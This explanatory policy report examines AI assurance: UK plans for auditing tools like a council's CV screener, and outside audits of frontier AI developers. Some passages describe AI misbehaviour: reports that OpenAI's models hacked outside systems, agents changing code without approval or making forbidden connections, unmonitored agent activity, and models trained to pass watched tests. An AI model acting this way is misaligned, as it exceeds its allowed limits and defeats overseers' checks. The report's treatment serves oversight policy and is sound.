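Suppose the council wants to hire somebody to audit its CV-screening tool for bias. The UK government considered three ways to help such a buyer. It treated certification of the tool itself as a separate question.

| | People | Processes | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Professional certification or registration | Certification | Accreditation |
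| What the council would learn | The auditor has the right skills, or has signed up to professional standards | The audit follows a method that meets a standard | An official body has found the firm competent, impartial and consistent |
| Advantages | Reassures customers and gives auditors a career path | Makes different firms' audits more alike, and helps firms sell abroad | Adds credibility, lets buyers look firms up and helps them sell abroad |
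| Drawbacks | Needs training and qualifications that barely exist | Slow, costly and hard to update | Few suitable standards to accredit against |

A certificate shows that someone has learned a particular subject, while registration requires them to show that their existing skills and experience meet a profession's standards. People must meet such standards to practise law or dentistry, but the government thought it premature to regulate AI assurance in the same way.

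The government gave priority to qualifying people over certifying processes. It pointed to growing interest from professional bodies, and to the UK Cyber Security Council, which has set a professional standard for a field with similar problems. Qualified people can also adapt to tools that a certified process may not fit. For example, an auditor who understands bias can design a sensible check for an unusual tool. The new profession would probably start with AI auditing because it is more mature than the rest of the field.

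Much of the argument, though, was that the alternatives weren't ready. Assurance firms often combine several methods for each customer, so certifying every method would be complicated. Good practice is still changing, and firms could become reluctant to improve a method once it was certified.

The government cites BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service as an example of what process certification might look like. BSI examines a customer's algorithms, models and data to verify that a system performs as intended. It bases the work on technical standards, including ISO/IEC 24027 for measuring bias, so that another team could repeat it. The council could one day know from a certificate against that standard that BSI and a rival firm measure bias in the same way. This would be valuable because even highly qualified auditors can use different measures and reach opposite conclusions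 about the same tool.

As an example of the costs of certification, the government cited the Common Criteria, an IT security scheme whose long approvals and high prices deterred many firms. The comparison is a little unfair, because under that scheme each maker has to pay to certify its own security products. An audit firm could certify its method for measuring bias once and spread the cost over all its customers. The risk of entrenching a bad method seems a better objection to certification than the price.

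Accreditation has the advantage of covering the whole firm, including its independence from customers. A well-qualified auditor may still work for an employer that lets clients soften the conclusions. But accreditation bodies need requirements to assess firms against, and assurance firms do such varied work that general requirements are hard to write. The government thought the most feasible near-term step was for accredited certifiers to examine how assurance firms manage their own work, much as UKAS's ISO/IEC 42001 project does for firms that certify AI management. That would show the council that an audit firm is well organised, but not that it is good at finding bias.

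Another weakness of a professional register, if it stayed voluntary, is that an AI auditor removed from it could go on selling audits to anyone who didn't check it, whereas a solicitor who is struck off can't carry on as a solicitor.

### The consortium

In June 2026 DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to prepare for an AI assurance profession. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium and lists the other founding members as UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, Wendy Hall and Adam Leon Smith. techUK runs a separate group that advises on behalf of industry.

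The consortium has an initial term of one year and five areas of work, which BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out:

- a framework of the skills that assurance work requires
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that providers need from customers
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with the EU and US
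- recommendations on how the profession should grow.

According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), work on the code, the framework and the information requirements was under way by late September. The UK still had no agreed set of skills for AI assurance and no professional body to enforce standards. The consortium has until about June 2027, so these gaps aren't a failure, but a council hiring an auditor in December 2026 has no more help than it had before the roadmap.

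Several members have a commercial interest in the outcome. BSI sells certification and training, and BCS registers IT professionals. Engineering Council's *Industry news* reports a BCS survey in which 82% of respondents thought IT professionals in high-impact AI jobs should be registered. BCS then recommended making registration a condition of every technology job in the public sector. Professional standards are hard to write without the organisations that know how to write them, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and the independent experts provide some balance. Still, none of the founding members represents the people AI systems make decisions about, such as job applicants, unless the Ada Lovelace Institute takes on that role.

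### Where the £11 million went

The 2025 roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. Most of the money appears to have gone to one organisation before then. On 21 January DSIT signed a contract with NPL, the UK's national measurement laboratory, to run a Centre for AI Measurement. The contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT for the four years from April 2026.

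The centre is part of the £11 million fund, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. If the whole contract comes from the fund, about £500,000 is left for everyone else before VAT, and with VAT the contract would exceed the fund. In September, however, techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The centre may also pass some money on, since the programme in National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions future funding opportunities.

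DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, on the grounds that no other supplier was technically suitable. The decision is defensible because AI testing is weak at establishing how uncertain a result is and whether another tester could reproduce it, and a laboratory that specialises in measurement is well placed to work out both. Assurance firms would also gain from shared methods that none of them would pay to develop alone. But start-ups hoping for grants to build products got a research centre instead, and the funding is only about £2.6 million a year.

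The centre is at an early stage. In September it asked for evidence about which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). It accepted responses until 9 October, and its official launch was due on 10 November.

### The present government

In July 2026 the government merged DSIT, the department behind the roadmap, into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Kanishka Narayan, who had launched the consortium as a junior minister, stayed on as AI minister with a seat in cabinet.

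Keeping the same minister is a good sign for the roadmap. At the consortium's launch, Narayan said that assurance would be "a massive part" of the government's efforts to use AI. The programme for the centre's launch included a video address from him and a keynote from an official in the new department. So the work is continuing, but the government doesn't seem to have renewed the roadmap's promises or set new dates for them. In the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan said a new AI taskforce aimed to boost growth, strengthen public services and create opportunities. Assurance could help with all three, but a minister who wants quick results could easily postpone it.

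### The American report that asked for a duty

The US government considered a more demanding approach in 2024. That March, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* after receiving more than 1,400 public comments.

NTIA described accountability as a chain in which developers and deployers disclose information about their systems, independent evaluators use it to check claims about those systems, and the results have consequences through regulation, the courts or lost customers. An audit achieves little if the auditor can't examine the system or if failing the audit has no consequences.

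Some of NTIA's eight recommendations resemble the 2025 UK roadmap. NTIA wanted guidelines for audits and auditors, more standard disclosures, and money for research, staff and testing tools. It also made three recommendations that have no equivalent in the UK roadmap: that agencies clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, make government suppliers adopt sound assurance practices, and require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI where needed.

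The report had no legal force, and the administration that commissioned it had less than a year left in office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, and the new administration gave more priority to adopting AI quickly. The OMB's 2025 rules kept some safeguards for the government's own high-impact systems, but they don't create a general requirement for private companies to have their AI evaluated.

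More than two years after NTIA's report, Americans are still discussing whether to do what it recommended. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls from politicians, companies and campaigners for independent assessment, and covers proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

### Singapore starts with firms

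Singapore's plan is voluntary, like the UK's, but its steps come in a different order. It began with tests of real products, in its pilot and then its sandbox, and went on to accredit testing firms, which the UK had thought premature a year earlier.

Singapore could move faster because it accredits firms only to test for a defined set of risks. The British government looked for one approach that would suit the whole market, from risk workshops to technical audits, and found the market too varied. It could have accredited a few firms for one narrow task, such as measuring bias in recruitment tools, while the consortium worked on the rest.

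The sandbox also encourages companies to try assurance, because it can make the first test easier and cheaper. Few companies have taken part so far, and those that accept a subsidised test may not pay full price for the next one. If many did, that would be useful evidence for the voluntary approach.

### Can a market grow without a legal duty?

Supporters of the voluntary approach think commercial pressure will be enough. In June 2026 techUK pointed to investors, insurers and procurement teams that have begun to ask for evidence. In 2021 CDEI likewise saw assurance as a market-based complement to regulation. On this view, a bank will pay for a good audit because a faulty lending model could cost it money, and a law would add paperwork but little safety.

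Making audits compulsory before anyone agrees on how to do them is also risky. New York City did so, but few employers published an audit, and some of the published audits relied on meaningless data. A legal duty can create demand for the cheapest document that satisfies the law. If the UK had required bias audits in 2021, the same might have happened nationwide.

Sceptics can answer that the UK has now tried persuasion for five years. CDEI described demand for assurance as limited in 2021, and Partnership on AI still found it weak in 2026. The UK government reported that 80% of specialised British assurance firms showed "growth signals", but this doesn't show that persuasion has worked. Firms can hire staff and raise money in the hope of future customers, or because of laws elsewhere. For example, a British vendor that wants to sell its recruitment tool in Ireland has to prepare for the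 EU's AI Act whatever the UK government decides.

Voluntary access can also disappear. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that its access has been under threat. An ordinary audit firm has much less bargaining power than the institute, which has government backing and some of the best testers in the world.

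Voluntary assurance probably works best where the company paying for it would also bear the loss if the AI failed. That may be true of a bank's fraud detector or a factory's robots, but with the council's tool the loss falls on the people it wrongly rejects, who seldom find out. Better auditors and a measurement centre won't change that, so somebody has to make the vendor or the council responsible for checking.

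Public purchasing could achieve some of this without a new law on private companies. NTIA recommended it for federal suppliers, and the British government could require an independent bias audit for any recruitment tool bought with public money. Vendors would then have a reason to pay for an audit, and their private customers could ask to see it. The requirement would be much more useful if the government also specified the audit method and who is qualified to use it, but it still needs the standards and the register that the consortium is working on to do so.

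## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers

If the vendor had built the council's CV-screening tool on a frontier model, a bias auditor could test how the tool scores applicants, but would have to trust the model's developer about how it trained the model and whether anybody could steal or alter it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of the non-profit AVERI published with 47 co-authors in January 2026, argues that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the frontier model the company uses.

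At the end of 2025, most outside assessors of frontier AI developers had no more access than ordinary users, and those with more had usually negotiated it in confidential contracts.

### What the assessor needs to see

Access comes in several grades, listed here roughly in order of how much the developer has to reveal:

| Access | What the assessor gets | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Policies and reports that the developer chooses to share | A safety policy with no section on a known risk |
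| Queries | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off | Whether the model can write a working cyberattack |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Samples of training and testing logs, and the power to remove every safeguard | Whether the developer reported only its best test results |
| Full internals ("white-box") | The numbers the model learned in training, its internal activity, and the chance to train it further | Abilities that ordinary tests don't bring out |
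| Company records and staff | Incident reports, meeting notes, records of computing use, interviews | Whether managers overruled the safety team |

Assessors need the last row because a sound product doesn't prove that the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may run research versions of a model with broader permissions than the public one, or give the model a new tool after the audit. It may also protect its stored models poorly, even if its public service is secure. A thief could then run a stolen model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

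Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving assessors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that details such as how much computing power it uses are commercially sensitive. Assessors can still examine such information by using monitored devices on the developer's premises or a secure computing environment.

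A secure environment should also stop the developer from watching the tests, since the developer could otherwise train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor often depends on the frontier developer it assesses for both money and access. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but the assessor may still soften a finding in the hope of being invited back. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to their independence. A specialist firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each, which is above both thresholds.

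Another problem is that many experts own shares in the companies they would assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would apply that rule strictly to the lead auditor and let other team members disclose their shares instead.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds a lot of work on AI risk. Such ties don't make a finding wrong, but assessors should disclose them along with any money from developers.

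The assessor also needs some control over the scope of the assessment, because a developer can get a favourable report by asking a narrow question, such as whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests. An assessor who learns that an internal agent can change the company's code without approval should be free to investigate that too.

The most contested issue is what outside assessors can publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, a summary of an October 2026 Reuters report, says that both companies tried to control this. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information. Two days after the summary appeared, Anthropic announced that the non-profit evaluator METR would publish the results of its risk assessments of the company.

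Some redactions are legitimate, since a report could contain instructions for an attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting the company correct factual errors and record its objections, then publishing a redacted version while the board gets the full one. That seems fair, as long as the company can't redact a conclusion just because it is embarrassing.

People who designed a safeguard are poor judges of whether it works. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, makes this point about firms that help a developer build its controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, so stricter independence rules could give it an advantage over less formal competitors. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires certifiers to keep the two jobs separate.

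### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that models don't break into other systems.
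2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that isn't supposed to reach the internet. Under the first layer, monitoring software should raise an alarm if the agent connects to an outside server. The internal team might discover that the software doesn't cover one of the test environments. The external assessor could stage some forbidden connections and count how many trigger an alarm. If the company then left the unmonitored environment running to save time, the board committee would be responsible for stepping in.

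The fourth layer exists because managers can ignore warnings. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but described it as only "a start". The text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

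Desai notes that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the external assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The four layers also leave open how much access the assessor gets, whether the public sees the findings, and what happens to a model whose controls fail. A developer that hired a firm for three weeks of queries and one that opened its records for a year would both have kept their promise.

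According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. On that timetable, they will choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors might use.

### The four AVERI levels

A shared scale would make it easier to tell those two assessments apart. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

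| Level | Time and access | What a conclusion rests on | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and a few internal documents | The assessor's own tests of one system, and the company's word for much of the rest | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial internals, decision records and interviews | Mostly evidence the assessor gathered, including repeats of some of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
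| AAL-3, high | Several years; full internals and all relevant records and staff | Continuous monitoring of training and releases, checked against records of computing use | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or with hardware before it arrives |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks designed to work even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

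Suppose the developer says its model can't reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-1 assessor might report that they found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of queries. An AAL-2 assessor could add that they had repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 assessor could also rule out a large, undisclosed training run that had produced a more dangerous model. At AAL-4, the evidence should convince even a rival government that nobody had secretly retrained the model for attacks.

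Assessments at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, mainly catch mistakes and are much less likely to expose a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues accept that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They still recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

The paper roughly estimates that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Neither was feasible in January 2026, and the co-authors' hopes of reaching them in 2027 depended on heavy investment. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which carry out or sell assessments. The paper nevertheless states openly what each level would miss.

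### What outsiders have found so far

Assessors from two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how the company monitors its own AI agents. They found serious gaps, including some agent activity that was not monitored at all, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), an automated summary of an article in The Decoder. OpenAI redacted large parts of the 61-page report, so outsiders can't tell exactly how serious the gaps are.

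The assessment took three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but it examined how a company uses AI internally, which most assessments at that level would barely cover. It also produced a useful finding that could not have come from querying a public chatbot.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Brundage and colleagues count one of these reviews, of a report on sabotage, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also reviewed part of the February 2026 report and accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. If that access lasts for months and includes decision records, the resulting assessment could be closer to AAL-2. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

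Google DeepMind's outside reviewers examined only one safety case, for one model. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. Both have the necessary expertise, but as competitors they have a stake in the results.

The best evidence that outside testing leads developers to make changes comes from government testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. It's difficult to know how often this happens because companies may not disclose every fix. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analyses only publicly available evidence of how companies respond.

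### State laws on audits

Three US states passed relevant laws in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of them.

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Its law also covers the auditor's access, how long to keep the results and what to publish. California is creating a register of AI auditors, and only those on the register will be allowed to offer or conduct AI audits, which is much stricter than the voluntary register planned in the UK. A second Californian law sets up working groups to write standards for auditors. Virginia has only asked a commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation.

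### The draft federal law

In June 2026, two members of Congress published a discussion draft with a more detailed scheme. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would apply it to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that.

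The verifier would get access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would have to report any significant limits on that access. A senior official at the verifier would sign each report, which would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

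A developer that broke the main audit rules could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, more than 600 times the maximum under New York City's bias audit law.

The main weakness of the draft is its definition of acceptable risk. Verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which include certain ways of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own policy, but weighing a possible medical breakthrough against a small chance of mass deaths is a political decision, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about it.

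The draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits after a catastrophe, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This might attract more firms to the work, but it would remove one of the usual reasons for auditors to be careful. Verifiers could still lose their licences, including for approving models that turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

The audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, but CAISI would publish summaries of the overall findings. The scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for only four or five rounds of audits. During those three years, states couldn't enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which could override at least part of the Illinois audit requirement.

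### Government testing before release

The US government also tests models itself. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

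In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The IAASB's rules require that users be able to see the criteria, and here the public can't. The council's vendor therefore shouldn't treat a model's release as evidence that the model passed any particular test, though the tests may be excellent and the testers may have access that no private firm could get.

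### Should audits be compulsory?

Under a voluntary system, the developers most in need of an audit can refuse one, and careful companies bear costs that their rivals avoid. Compulsory audits would fix both problems, and the fees seem affordable. Two AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each would come to 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the federal draft, though staff time and delayed releases would add to that.

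The shortage of qualified assessors is a good reason to start by auditing a handful of companies, but not to wait until there are enough auditors for the whole industry. Opponents can point out that many of the people with the right expertise work for the developers, but few audits would be needed at first. If each audit took a team three months, three teams could audit six developers twice a year. A lead auditor could also hire specialists for particular parts of the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest.

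A more serious objection is that the methods aren't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Huo (2026) reports similar doubts about the science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. These doubts apply mainly to predictions about what a model will do. An assessor doesn't need new science to establish whether a company monitors all its agents, follows its release procedure or secures its models properly, and the gaps at OpenAI were in practices like these.

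Compulsory audits could also create false confidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might use a clean report from a shallow audit to defend itself in court. Financial audits have been compulsory for decades and still failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard.

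Requiring every report to state its level of assurance and what the assessor didn't examine would help, as would overseeing auditors through measures such as the public registers and disciplinary procedures described in Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*. Neither would stop people from reading only the headline. A first law would probably do the least harm if it limited compulsory audits to facts that assessors can already check and left elected officials to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.
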